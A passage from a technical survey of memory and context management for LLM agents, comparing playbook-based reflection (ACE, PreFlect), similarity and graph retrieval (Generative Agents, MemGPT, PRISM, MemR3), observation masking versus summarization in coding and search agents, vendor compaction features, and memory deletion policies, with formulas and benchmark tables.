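Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, think language models do better with long, detailed advice than with a few short lessons, and can pick out the relevant parts themselves. They worry mainly about models repeatedly rewriting their notes. They tracked Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system that rewrites its whole memory after each task, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. After 60 updates, the memory contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model condensed the memory to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no memory.

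Their method, ACE, avoids full rewrites by storing advice as separate bullet points in what they call a playbook. Each bullet contains one strategy, fact or common mistake, with an ID and two counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. The method has three roles:

- The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context and marks which bullets were useful or misleading.
- The Reflector examines the trajectory and extracts lessons, sometimes over several rounds.
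- The Curator turns the lessons into a few new or changed bullets.

Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook and removes near-duplicates, so no model ever has the chance to summarize the whole thing away.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles, the average AppWorld score rose from 42.4% to 59.4% when the agent learned from training tasks with known solutions. Without those solutions, the score still reached 57.2%, because the agent could run its code to see whether it worked. An agent that kept updating its playbook during the test scored 56.1% when it started with an empty playbook and 59.5% when it started with one built in training.

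Most of the gain came without the separate reflection step. A version with no Reflector and only one pass over the training tasks scored 55.1%. Adding the Reflector raised the score to 56.8%, and repeated passes over the training tasks accounted for the rest of the gain. Every version kept lessons in its playbook, so the comparison is evidence about how to organize reflection, not about whether to store lessons.

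On two financial analysis tests, ACE raised average accuracy from 69.1% to 81.9% when it had the correct answers to training questions. Feedback mattered more on these tests than on AppWorld. One of them, FiNER, requires the model to label terms in financial reports, and nothing in the task reveals a wrong label. When ACE learned during that test without the answers, accuracy dropped from 70.7% to 67.3%.

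Zhang and colleagues accept that some tasks don't need a long playbook. HotpotQA, for instance, often benefits more from brief instructions on how to search and combine evidence. ReasoningBank performed worse when it retrieved more items, but this doesn't directly contradict their view, since the added items came from progressively less similar tasks and nobody had merged them or checked them against one another.

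### PreFlect: criticizing the plan before acting

Reflecting after a failure is too late if the agent has already deleted an important file. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) add in *PreFlect* that retries take a lot of computation, and that failed attempts and their corrections stay in the context, where they can distract the model. Their agent uses lessons from past trajectories to criticize its plan before carrying it out.

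The researchers prepared the lessons in advance. An agent attempted questions from two other datasets three times each, and a language model compared the successes and failures on questions with mixed results. The model merged its findings into a list of planning errors, which the researchers reduced to three general types: failing to check an answer against every condition in the question, choosing an unsuitable tool, and reading a source too superficially. Each type comes with examples of agents making the error and avoiding it.

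When the agent writes a plan, a reflector compares it with this list, and the agent revises the plan if the reflector finds a problem. The agent can also make a new plan when it gets stuck, which the reflector checks too. In one example, the agent needed the meaning of a symbol on a website that no longer existed. After 14 steps without success, it planned to look for an image of the site's banner in a web archive. The reflector pointed out that the browsing tool could not retrieve images, so the agent changed its plan and read the archived page's source text, which led it to a glossary with the answer.

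GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. On its 165 validation questions, GPT-4.1 in the open-source agent framework Smolagents scored 46.06%. Adding Reflexion raised the score to 49.70%, and adding PreFlect instead raised it to 58.18%. The PreFlect runs cost $54.48, 17.64% more than the $46.31 for Smolagents alone. But the agent answered 96 questions correctly with PreFlect and 76 without it, so the cost per correct answer fell from about 61 cents to 57. These costs leave out the one-time work of preparing PreFlect's error list.

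Without the list of things to look for, the agent still criticized its plans but scored only 50.30%, hardly better than with Reflexion. Without the ability to make new plans midway, it scored 51.52%. So looking ahead helped mainly when the agent had a specific list to work from, and the researchers had to edit that list by hand.

### Write once, read many times

A Reflexion agent generates a critique and uses it on one task. Writing a lesson to a shared store takes about as much compute, but the lesson is then available for every later task of the same kind. Supporters therefore consider reflection worth the compute if the agent does enough similar work.

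In the ReasoningBank experiments, an agent without memory used 50,847 tokens per task. With ReasoningBank, the agent itself used 49,306, even with the lessons to read, because it needed fewer steps. Judging the trajectory and writing new lessons took another 3,748, bringing the total to about 53,055, 4.3% more than without memory. The agent also succeeded more often, so tokens per solved task fell from about 126,000 to 109,000.

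If the developer stopped adding lessons, the agent would no longer use tokens for judging and writing, but it could continue to save tokens by using the stored lessons. On these figures, the savings from about one and a half later tasks would offset the extra 2,207 tokens used in each learning task. This assumes that the later tasks resemble the earlier ones and the lessons stay correct.

A long playbook costs more to read, but prompt caching can offset most of the added cost. When Zhang and colleagues tested ACE with GPT-5.1, 91.8% of input tokens came from the cache, which cut the input bill by 82.6%. Caching saves less when an agent keeps editing its playbook. Building the playbook was also cheaper than with rival methods. On FiNER, tokens cost $2.90 with ACE and $17.70 with Dynamic Cheatsheet, mostly because ACE did not regenerate its whole memory after every question.

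## The case for retrieving only relevant memories

ExpeL and ACE put every stored lesson into the agent's prompt, which becomes impractical with thousands of lessons. Supporters of retrieval think the store can keep growing if the model reads only the few entries it needs for the current call. They expect this to use less compute than rereading everything, and often to be more accurate because the prompt contains less irrelevant text.

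*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example of the second benefit. It describes a simulated town with 25 characters, each controlled by ChatGPT. One of them, Isabella, works in a café. When the model used a summary of all her experiences to answer what she was passionate about, it gave a bland reply about collaborating on events and keeping the café clean. When it read only the relevant memories, it mentioned making people feel welcome and planning events such as the café's Valentine's Day party.

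### Searching by similarity

Most systems find relevant memories with embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The harness computes a vector for each memory it stores. When a request arrives, the harness computes the request's vector q and compares it with each memory's vector m, using cosine similarity:

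$$\cos(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and usually much lower if the texts have little in common. In top-k retrieval, the harness places the k highest-scoring memories in the context. No language model has to read the store, so the search is fast even when the store is large.

*On the Structural Memory of LLM Agents* (2024) describes two refinements. In reranking, a language model reads the search results and moves the most useful ones to the top. In iterative retrieval, it rewrites the query and searches again.

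### Adding recency and importance

Similarity ignores how old a memory is and how much the event mattered. Park and colleagues therefore combine three quantities:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_1 \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_2 \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_3 \cdot \text{relevance}$$

- Recency is 0.995 to the power h, where h is the number of simulated hours since the agent last retrieved the memory.
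- Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives each new memory. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking someone on a date got an 8.
- Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation.

The harness rescales each quantity so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. All three weights α are 1. Suppose a student agent is deciding what to study for a chemistry test and has four memories, with these invented figures:

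| Memory | Hours | Rating | Cosine | Recency + importance + relevance, rescaled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test covers chapters 4 to 6 | 48 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.73 + 0.50 + 1.00 | 2.23 |
| A painful breakup | 12 | 9 | 0.20 | 0.93 + 1.00 + 0.00 | 1.93 |
| Eating breakfast | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 + 0.00 + 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Titration comes up every year | 300 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.00 + 0.13 + 0.83 | 0.96 |

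With k = 2, the agent reads only the memories about the chapters and the breakup. The tip about titration ranks last, behind the memory of breakfast, although similarity alone would have put it second. This ranking may suit a simulated person, since people dwell on breakups, but it would be a mistake in an assistant that answers questions. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this score.

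A store of observations also lacks conclusions. When asked whom he would like to spend an hour with, a character named Klaus chose Wolfgang, a dorm neighbor he often passed but barely knew. To get better answers, Park and colleagues had the agents reflect periodically:

1. The harness adds up the importance ratings of recent events and starts a reflection when the sum exceeds 150. This happened two or three times per simulated day.
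2. The model reads the 100 latest memories and writes three general questions, such as what topic Klaus is passionate about.
3. The harness retrieves memories for each question.
4. The model draws conclusions and cites the memories behind them. The harness stores the conclusions alongside the ordinary memories, so later reflections can build on them.

With reflections, Klaus chose Maria, who shares his interest in research. Human raters judged how believable the agents' interview answers were, and the researchers found that reflection was critical to good performance. But believable answers can be inaccurate, and failing to retrieve the relevant memory remained one of the most common errors.

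### Paging, fact extraction and graphs

Packer, Wooders and colleagues let the model itself decide what to load in *MemGPT* (2023). An operating system can give programs more memory than the computer has by moving data between fast memory and the disk. MemGPT does the same with the context window. Du describes its three levels:

- The main context holds the instructions, recent messages and currently relevant records.
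- Recall storage is a searchable database of all past messages.
- Archival storage holds documents and long-term knowledge, indexed by embeddings.

The model calls functions to search the archive or to write a fact into its main context, and it can make several such calls before replying. But if nothing in the context points to an archived fact, the model may never search for it. Du calls this failure "memory blindness".

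Mem0 does more processing when text enters the store. As it extracts new facts from a conversation, it updates existing entries, so a user's new job can replace the old one. Graph memories also record how facts relate. A-Mem writes notes and links them to related notes, which it can revise later. Zep builds a graph of facts and records when each fact was true and when the system learned it. These dates should help the agent tell outdated facts from current ones.

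Memory retrieval systems have the clearest advantage when a history is too long to replay. *Capability-Driven Self-Evolution of Agent Memory* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) tested several of them with Qwen3.8-27B on LongMemEval-M, whose histories exceed one million tokens. Mem0 scored 62.5% and A-Mem 67.3%. The paper's own system reached 75.5% after a language model repeatedly rewrote its code to fix particular types of error. Building the memory stores took millions of tokens per question, because each question has its own history.

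### PRISM: following the cheapest path

A passage can contain the answer to a question without resembling it. In *PRISM* (2026), Peng, Wan and colleagues try to reach such passages through a graph. Each passage of conversation is linked to the themes, single facts and people or places in it. Further links mark relations such as "caused", "happened before" and "changed into". PRISM then answers a question in four steps:

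1. It classifies the question. Words such as "when" or "why" often settle this, and otherwise a language model can decide.
2. It finds starting points by searching the passages, themes, facts and entities for text similar to the question.
3. It follows eight permitted types of path from these starting points to passages, and gives each passage the cost of the cheapest path that reaches it.
4. A language model reads summaries of the ten cheapest passages and picks five. The answering model reads only those five summaries.

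The cost of a path is

$$\text{cost} = (1 - \cos(q, a)) + \sum_i (c_i + h)$$

where a is the vector of the starting point, c_i is the cost of the i-th link and h is a small penalty for each link. For a "when" question, links that mark time cost half as much, and for a "why" question, causal links do.

Take the question "Why did Melanie switch from clarinet to violin?" and a passage about a violin recital that moved her. If the passage's similarity to the question is 0.35, reaching it directly costs 0.65. Suppose another entry, about the switch itself, has a similarity of 0.90 and a causal link to the recital with a normal cost of 0.60. With the discount and a penalty of 0.05, that path costs 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.45, so the recital moves up the ranking. Without the discount the path would cost 0.75, and the direct route would be cheaper. (The figures are invented.)

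Peng and colleagues tested PRISM on 1,540 LoCoMo questions with GPT-4o-mini. MAGMA is another graph memory.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Context tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full context | 48.1 | 26,031 |
| Mem0 | 66.9 | 1,764 |
| Mem0 with a graph | 68.4 | 3,616 |
| MAGMA | 68.8 | 3,370 |
| PRISM | 83.1 | 2,023 |

With GPT-5.5 as the answering model, PRISM reached 89.1% using the same context.

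The 35-point lead over full context is probably far too large. *Knowing What is Missing* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 76.3% for full context with the same answering model and benchmark. The full-context score of 48.1% is also inconsistent with the scores for the four question types in the same table, which average about 58% when weighted by number of questions. Against 76.3%, PRISM's lead would be about seven points, although the two studies used different models as graders.

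The graph paths made no measurable difference either. When Peng and colleagues switched them off, accuracy stayed the same, and the candidate passages were identical for 1,536 of the 1,540 questions. The researchers checked 50 of the multi-hop questions by hand and found that only 6% needed a path of this kind. Letting the model choose five of the ten passages mainly shortened the context. Without that step, the context doubled to 4,108 tokens and accuracy was 82.5%, a difference within sampling noise. PRISM's accuracy on LoCoMo therefore comes from a good similarity search.

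LoCoMo-Plus, a harder version of the benchmark, has more questions that don't resemble their answers. *T-Mem* (2026) presents a system that stores extra cues with each memory to link it to such questions. The system's accuracy fell by 5.45 points from LoCoMo to LoCoMo-Plus, while the drop for Mem0 and A-Mem was nearly ten times as large. Commercial models that read the full history lost about 45 points, so reading everything doesn't solve this problem.

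PRISM's token count covers only what the answering model reads. It leaves out the model call that selects passages, the occasional call that classifies the question, and the work of building the graph. The main comparison doesn't include response times, but the selection and classification calls run one after another before the answer, so they must add some delay.

### Letting the model decide when it has enough

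PRISM never checks whether the passages it found are sufficient. Reflective retrieval adds that check. MemR3, the system that Du and colleagues built, works with any existing store:

1. After each search, the model updates two lists: the evidence it has found and the gaps that remain.
2. The harness removes the retrieved passages from the context and keeps only the lists.
3. The model chooses whether to search again with a query aimed at a gap, reason further about the evidence, or answer.
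4. The harness never returns the same passage twice. If a search finds nothing new, the model has to reason about what it already has, and after five rounds it has to answer.

In one example, the model has to work out how much time passed between the adoptions of two pets, Toby and Buddy. It finds that Toby's owner adopted him on July 11, 2023, and that someone mentioned Buddy around October 19. It then lists Buddy's adoption date as missing, searches for it, and eventually gives the correct answer of three months.

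On LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini, MemR3 reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 75.5% for a single similarity search and 76.3% for full context. With GPT-4.1-mini, it reached 86.8%, compared with 79.5% for a single search and 89.0% for full context. On LongMemEval-S, MemR3 beat full context with five of six models, all but GPT-5-mini, while retrieving between 1% and 5% of the history. Full context also won with the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra, using 16 to 17 times as many input tokens. Retrieval therefore uses far fewer input tokens, but it may not be more accurate with models that handle long contexts well.

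Removing the passages after each round greatly improves accuracy. When the researchers left them in the context, accuracy on LoCoMo fell to 68.5%, below that of a single search. But the model's lists can omit crucial details. In a manual check of 152 questions, the searches found the necessary evidence for 129, but the model failed to preserve it for 24 of those and answered almost all 24 incorrectly. Supporters of keeping the full record object to rewriting because it can lose such details, though here the model has the question when it selects what to keep.

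The first search matters more than the later ones. For 192 LoCoMo questions, the first search found none of the evidence, and with GPT-4o-mini the later searches recovered about a third of that evidence. The agent answered 46% of these questions correctly, compared with 90% of those where the first search found everything. The model can also search longer than it needs to. In one case it had correctly answered that someone painted a picture in 2022, but kept looking for the exact date until it reached the limit.

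In *MGRetrieval*, Wang and Dong (2026) criticize MemR3 for having the model write new queries without knowing what the store contains. Their system assigns keywords to each memory when storing it. When a question arrives, a model picks the relevant keywords from the store's list, and the harness first retrieves memories that match all of them. If the model finds the evidence insufficient, the harness tries smaller combinations, which match more memories. For example, one search began with "James adventure book" and continued with "James adventure". The model keeps the important memories from each round, and the search ends when the model judges them sufficient, when the combinations run out, or after four rounds. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) offers modest support for telling the model what the store contains before it searches. Showing the model a summary of the store first raised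 the LoCoMo score from 59.8% to 61.4%.

The following results are for LoCoMo with Qwen2.5-14B. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer, so the scores are lower than those from a grader that judges meaning.

| Method | F1 | Model calls | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 37.0 | 1 | 21,332 | 2.56 |
| One similarity search | 32.2 | 1 | 2,091 | 3.31 |
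| MemR3 | 36.4 | 3.27 | 5,169 | 12.77 |
| MGRetrieval | 43.6 | 2.23 | 5,799 | 6.98 |

MGRetrieval had the best score here, but with Qwen3-14B its 41.9 was almost the same as the 41.5 for full history. With Qwen2.5-14B, 2.5 points of its score come from a final step that puts answers into a standard format, such as by changing "three days ago" to a date. The table also leaves out the tokens used by a smaller model that handles the keywords, about 790 per question and 1,180 per stored memory.

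Full history was the fastest method on these fairly short dialogues. On the much longer histories of LongMemEval-S, Du and colleagues found that full context was the slowest of three methods. With GPT-4o-mini, it took 11.0 seconds, compared with 3.9 for MemR3 and 1.5 for a single search. Searching in several rounds is therefore faster than using the full history only when the history is long enough that processing it takes more time than the extra calls.

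Extra rounds soon bring little new evidence. *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026), which trains a model to write the queries, found that at least 92% of the evidence gained after the first search had arrived by round five. In *RippleMem* (2026), the check itself used about 2,900 tokens per LoCoMo question. It was also imprecise, triggering a second search for 93% of the questions with no answer in the dialogue and 61% of those with one.

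### How many memories to retrieve

Every method that selects memories has to limit how many it returns. Precision is the share of retrieved entries that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant entries that are retrieved. *Thought-Retriever* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that requires four passages when only two fit in the context. A perfect search would then have 100% precision but only 50% recall. Raising the limit to eight passages would make room for all four, but at least half of the retrieved text would be irrelevant.

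Their solution is to store conclusions from earlier answers and retrieve those along with the raw passages. Since one conclusion can draw on several passages, two conclusions might cover all four. The system discards a conclusion if the model could not answer the original question or if a very similar one is already stored. Retrieving conclusions makes better use of the space, but it reintroduces the risk that the model's rewriting leaves out a detail or gets it wrong.

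The best number of memories to retrieve, k, depends on the task. When PRISM selected three passages instead of five, recall fell by 2.3 points but accuracy did not measurably change, probably because most LoCoMo questions need only one piece of evidence. In the ReasoningBank experiments, agents did best with the lessons from a single past task. Chen, Feng and colleagues note that broader retrieval can help with questions about several sessions, but can also bring personal details into answers where they don't belong. A fixed k is a compromise between such cases. The system described in *Evoking User Memory* adapts to the query, using ordinary top-k retrieval when the query closely matches stored memories and expanding the search step by step when it does not.

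### Retrieval for coding agents

A question about a past conversation makes it fairly clear what to search for, but a coding task gives much less guidance. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents benefit from memories of other kinds of programming work. For each of six benchmarks, the store contained only memories from the other five. Before starting a task, the agent wrote a short plan, and the harness retrieved the three memories most similar to that plan.

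Short, general insights raised GPT-5-mini's average success rate from 52.3% to 56.0%, while raw trajectories raised it only to 53.4%. A task counted as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. Results also improved as the memory store grew from a quarter of its full size to full size, which supports the view that a large store helps if the agent reads only a few entries.

Kim and colleagues then tried reranking and rewriting to improve the search on three of the benchmarks. For reranking, a language model chose the three most helpful memories from 20 candidates. For rewriting, it adapted the retrieved memories to the new task.

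| Retrieval method | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| No memory | 58.4 |
| Reranking by a language model | 59.8 |
| Rewriting for the task | 60.8 |
| Plain embedding search | 63.0 |

Both additions used extra model calls and did worse than plain search, though the differences were small. Plain search beat reranking by roughly nine tasks out of 290.

The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of predicting, at the start of a multi-step task, which knowledge the agent will need. Unlike a model choosing passages for a LoCoMo question, which can see what is missing, a model choosing advice for a software repair doesn't yet know which command will fail on the tenth turn. The most useful memories were also often about a different subject. Most of the gains came from general working habits, and only 5.5% came from reusing an algorithm or a problem-specific method. In one case, a lesson from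 short programming puzzles about writing a quick test helped an agent fix a bug in Django, a large web framework.

Memories that are only superficially similar to the task could also do harm. One agent tried to apply a routine for writing files in R to a C++ program. Kim and colleagues suggest retrieving memories at each step, so the agent can search for help with the problem it has actually encountered.

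## The case for pruning by simple rules

A retrieval system has to predict which memories an agent will need. Supporters of pruning think it is usually enough to make the much simpler assumption that an agent needs recent tool output and can do without old output. Once an agent has read a file or a test log, it writes down its conclusion and acts on it, so the original text mostly takes up space. Ordinary code can remove that text by age, without a model call. Anthropic's guide to context engineering describes clearing old tool results as one of the safest ways to shorten a context. The same reasoning applies to a memory store, where a rule can delete entries that are old, redundant or associated with failure.

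### Masking and summarization

Lindenbauer and colleagues, most of them at the software company JetBrains, compared pruning by rule with having a model condense the record. Write turn i as T_i = (r_i, a_i, o_i), for its reasoning, action and observation. Before turn t, observation masking changes only the observations:

$$o'_i = o_i \ \text{ when } t - i \le M, \qquad o'_i = p_i \ \text{ when } t - i > M$$

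M is the number of recent turns whose output stays in full, and p_i is a short placeholder, such as a note that the harness omitted eight lines. The agent's reasoning and actions all remain, so it can still see which commands it ran.

Summarization has a model π′ rewrite the older turns. The harness waits until N + M turns have accumulated since the last summary, then requests a new one:

$$s_t \sim \pi'(\,\cdot \mid c,\; s_{old},\; T_{k+1}, \dots, T_{t-1-M})$$

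The summarizer receives an instruction c, the previous summary, and all the turns after turn k, where that summary ended, except the latest M. The agent then continues with the system prompt, the request, the new summary and those M turns. The JetBrains team kept ten turns in full under both methods and set N to 21, so the first summary came after 31 turns and covered the oldest 21.

Consider the coding agent from the earlier example, with s = 5,000 starting tokens, d = 2,000 tokens per turn and T = 50 calls. If q is the share of tool output in a turn, masking reduces the total reading to

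$$Ts + (1-q)\,d\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2} + q\,d\left(MT - \frac{M(M+1)}{2}\right)$$

The last bracket counts the observations that the model reads in full. The number per call rises from zero to ten over the first eleven calls and then stays at ten, for a total of 445, compared with 1,225 under full replay. With q = 0.84, the three terms are 250,000, 392,000 and 747,600. Ignoring the placeholders, the total falls from 2.7 million tokens to about 1.39 million, and the last context shrinks from 103,000 tokens to about 37,500.

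The context still grows under masking because the model's own text accumulates. Summarization keeps the context bounded but starts later. In the example, the summarizing agent reads 1.9 million tokens over 50 calls, even without counting the summaries. It reads fewer tokens than the masking agent only in runs of about 140 turns or more.

### The JetBrains study

Lindenbauer and colleagues ran SWE-agent on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified, with up to 250 turns per bug. They tested five model configurations, two of which let the model generate extended reasoning before it acts. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

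| Model | Solved, unpruned (%) | Solved, masked (%) | Solved, summarized (%) | Cost per bug, unpruned ($) | Cost, masked ($) | Cost, summarized ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 ± 3.3 | 15.0 ± 3.1 | 16.0 ± 3.3 | 1.12 ± 0.18 | 0.55 ± 0.09 | 0.50 ± 0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0 ± 3.7 | 24.6 ± 3.8 | 24.8 ± 3.9 | 0.51 ± 0.07 | 0.46 ± 0.05 | 0.51 ± 0.06 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 ± 4.3 | 54.8 ± 4.4 | 53.8 ± 4.2 | 1.29 ± 0.26 | 0.61 ± 0.06 | 0.64 ± 0.06 |
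| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 ± 4.1 | 35.6 ± 4.2 | 36.0 ± 4.1 | 0.41 ± 0.08 | 0.18 ± 0.03 | 0.24 ± 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4 ± 4.3 | 36.4 ± 4.2 | 31.4 ± 4.0 | 0.56 ± 0.10 | 0.24 ± 0.04 | 0.25 ± 0.05 |

Masking cut the cost by more than half in four of the five configurations, and it was cheaper than summarization in all of them except Qwen3-32B. The savings were smaller for Qwen3-32B with thinking, whose runs had a median length of only 15 turns. Most of those runs ended before summarization could begin, and masking affected only their last few turns.

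In the first four rows, neither method changed the solve rate by more than 3.2 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But on the same 500 bugs, masking lowered the solve rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking by 4.0 points (interval 0.2 to 7.8), and summarization lowered it by 9.0 (interval 5.2 to 13.0). So the study supports masking over summarization more consistently than it supports pruning over keeping everything.

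Summarization was more expensive partly because agents worked for longer. With Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned off, a run averaged 52 turns with summaries, 44 with masking and 50 with the full record. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that a summary hides signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. The calls that produced the summaries also made up as much as 7.2% of the total cost. In a test on 150 bugs, the researchers added reflection by asking the summarizer to criticize the agent's progress as well. The agent took more turns but didn't solve more bugs.

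They also tried a hybrid that masks from the start and summarizes only as a last resort. It summarizes once 43 turns have accumulated beyond the latest ten, because a masked context is then about as long as an unpruned one after 21 turns. On 50 bugs with Qwen3-Coder 480B, it cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarization alone. It also raised the solve rate by 2.6 points, though that is only about one bug. With the original setting of 21 turns, the hybrid lost its cost advantage.

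Even a simple rule needs tuning. In OpenHands, another coding agent, a ten-turn window sharply reduced the solve rate, while a 58-turn window matched summarization on a 50-bug sample. Lindenbauer and colleagues think this may be because OpenHands keeps failed attempts at a command in its history, whereas SWE-agent removes some of them. A ten-turn window therefore holds less useful output in OpenHands.

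### Newer models and search agents

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, tested masking with newer open models on 201 bugs from the same benchmark, using mini-SWE-agent, a simpler agent that works through shell commands. Masking with a ten-turn window changed the share of bugs solved by −0.5 points for Qwen3.6-27B and +2.0 points for Qwen3-Coder-30B, both too small to distinguish from no effect. Summarization made no detectable difference to those two models but lowered the solve rate of Qwen3.8-27B by 7.8 points. Masking reduced inference cost by 19% to 25% when cached and new text had the same price, but raised it sharply when cached text was ten times cheaper.

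Masking can also keep a long run from failing. GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 171 steps per bug, and some unpruned runs failed because they hit the context limit. Masking old output in occasional batches raised the model's solve rate by 7.8 points on 115 bugs, mainly by avoiding those failures.

But the same experiments cast doubt on the idea that old output is useless. Yang and colleagues found that only 12% of tool-output tokens were out of date. A ten-turn window removes far more than that, including a lot of text that is still correct. The researchers also turned thinking off where they could, so we can't tell from their results whether the loss with Gemini 2.5 Flash would recur in newer thinking models.

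Search agents gained more from masking, but mainly when the model was not already good at the task. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, kept only the latest five turns of search results and web pages. They tested this on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of documents. These results are for the best of their three search engines:

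| Model | Unmasked (%) | Masked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 48.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 62.9 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 72.5 | 76.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79.4 | 79.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 80.7 | 79.6 |

On GAIA, which uses the live web, masking lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score from 72.8% to 68.0%. Zhang and colleagues think masking helps a moderately capable model because it can't yet separate evidence from noise, but hurts a stronger model, which can, by removing evidence it would have used. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, masking corrected about three wrong answers for each right answer it spoiled. With GPT-OSS-120B the ratio was about one to one, so the average stayed the same even though many individual answers changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash doesn't quite fit the pattern, because it gained 3.8 points from a high starting score.

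Attention measurements give some support for discarding old tool output. In three of the models, tool output made up over 85% of the tokens but received only 25.6% of the attention to past turns, while the model's own reasoning received 53.7%. Attention to a piece of output also dropped steeply after the following turn. However, masked agents made 20 to 74 more tool calls per question with this search engine, so part of the improvement may come from searching more rather than from reading less noise.

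Pruning rules should exempt error messages, because the agent needs them to correct its next call. Zhang and colleagues never masked error messages in their main experiments. When they masked them in a smaller test with Qwen3.5-9B, the failure rate for opening pages rose from 20.4% to 24.6%.

### What current tools do when the context fills

AI companies offer both methods. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a form of masking that developers can switch on for Claude. By default, once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, it replaces the oldest tool results with placeholders and keeps the latest three tool uses. Developers can exempt particular tools or set a minimum number of tokens for each clearing to remove. The application keeps the complete history, while Claude reads the shortened version. If the agent has a memory tool, Claude receives a warning as the limit approaches and can save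 important results to a file before they are cleared.

For most long conversations, though, Anthropic recommends summarization, which AI companies call compaction. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude writes the summary on the company's servers, either when the application asks for it or when the context reaches a set length. The latest turns can stay unchanged, and the agent can continue working while Claude writes the summary.

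Claude Code automatically compacts its context as it approaches the limit. It carries over the five most recently used files, but Anthropic notes that if a file is longer than 5,000 tokens, it keeps only the path so that Claude can reopen the file. Compaction therefore combines a model's summary with a simple rule based on recency and size.

OpenAI also offers compaction at a threshold that the developer sets. Its server returns an encrypted item that carries the earlier state and reasoning forward in fewer tokens. The item isn't human-readable, so developers can't directly check what it left out. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes Inspect, a tool for testing AI models. Inspect lets developers compact the context when it reaches 90% of the window, and can warn the model to save its notes beforehand.

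### Scoring memories for deletion

Masking removes text from the context of a single task. A memory store that spans many tasks needs its own rule for what to delete. Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tests one called TraceRetain. After each task the agent stores a summary of its attempt, including whether it succeeded. Once the store exceeds its capacity, the harness gives each memory i a score at task t:

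$$s_i = \sum_j w_j \, \phi_j(m_i, t)$$

Each φ is a measurable feature of the memory m_i, and each w is the weight on that feature. The features cover:

- the attempt itself, including whether it succeeded, how few steps it took and how specific the record is;
- its use since then, including how often and how recently the harness retrieved it, how similar it was to those tasks, and how they turned out;
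- its age and how much it duplicates other memories.

The harness deletes the lowest-scoring memories. In one version, Reddy set the scoring weights by hand to favor specific, successful and frequently used memories. In the other, called CEM, a search procedure tried different sets of weights on 20 tasks and refined the best ones. Neither version needs extra model calls to score memories.

Reddy tested GPT-5-mini on the ALFWorld household tasks, retrieving five memories for each task. Every store except the unlimited one held at most 50 memories. The first results column shows the average of two runs. For the last column, the agent filled its memory on 100 practice tasks and then attempted 50 new ones.

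| Deletion policy | 100 ordinary tasks | 200 ordinary tasks | 100 tasks with distractors | 50 new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 86.0 | 182 | 88 | 39 |
| Keep everything | 97.5 | 192 | 95 | 47 |
| Delete the oldest | 96.0 | 190 | 94 | 48 |
| TraceRetain, hand-set weights | 97.5 | 190 | 96 | 48 |
| TraceRetain, CEM | 96.0 | 192 | 97 | 49 |

Memory clearly helped, but the choice of deletion policy made little difference on ordinary tasks. Even an agent that deleted memories at random solved 96 of 100 tasks in both runs. This supports simple pruning, since a small store also did as well as one two to four times its size. The evidence is weaker for harder tasks, because every agent with a memory scored close to perfect.

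In a harder test, Reddy followed each real memory with three distractors, so 75% of what the agent wrote was noise. Each distractor had the current task's description but the content of a failed attempt. The unlimited store grew to 400 entries, and the share of retrieved memories that recorded a success on the same or a closely related task fell from 20.2% to 12.4%. That share fell from 15.8% to 3.8% when the harness deleted the oldest entries, but only from 16.9% to 16.6% with CEM. Similarity search couldn't filter out the distractors because their descriptions matched the task so closely.

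The effect on success was much smaller, with the policies solving between 94 and 97 tasks, a difference within sampling noise. Reddy points out that the test favors TraceRetain because its score penalizes the kind of failed, repetitive entries he added. TraceRetain would have much more trouble with false memories that the harness has recorded as successes, which a real store might contain.

### Judging a memory by what follows

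Memory Worth uses a single measure of a memory's quality, based on the outcomes of the tasks in which it appeared. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, has the harness keep two counters per memory, one for successes and one for failures:

$$MW(m) = \frac{\text{hits}^+(m)}{\text{hits}^+(m) + \text{hits}^-(m)}$$

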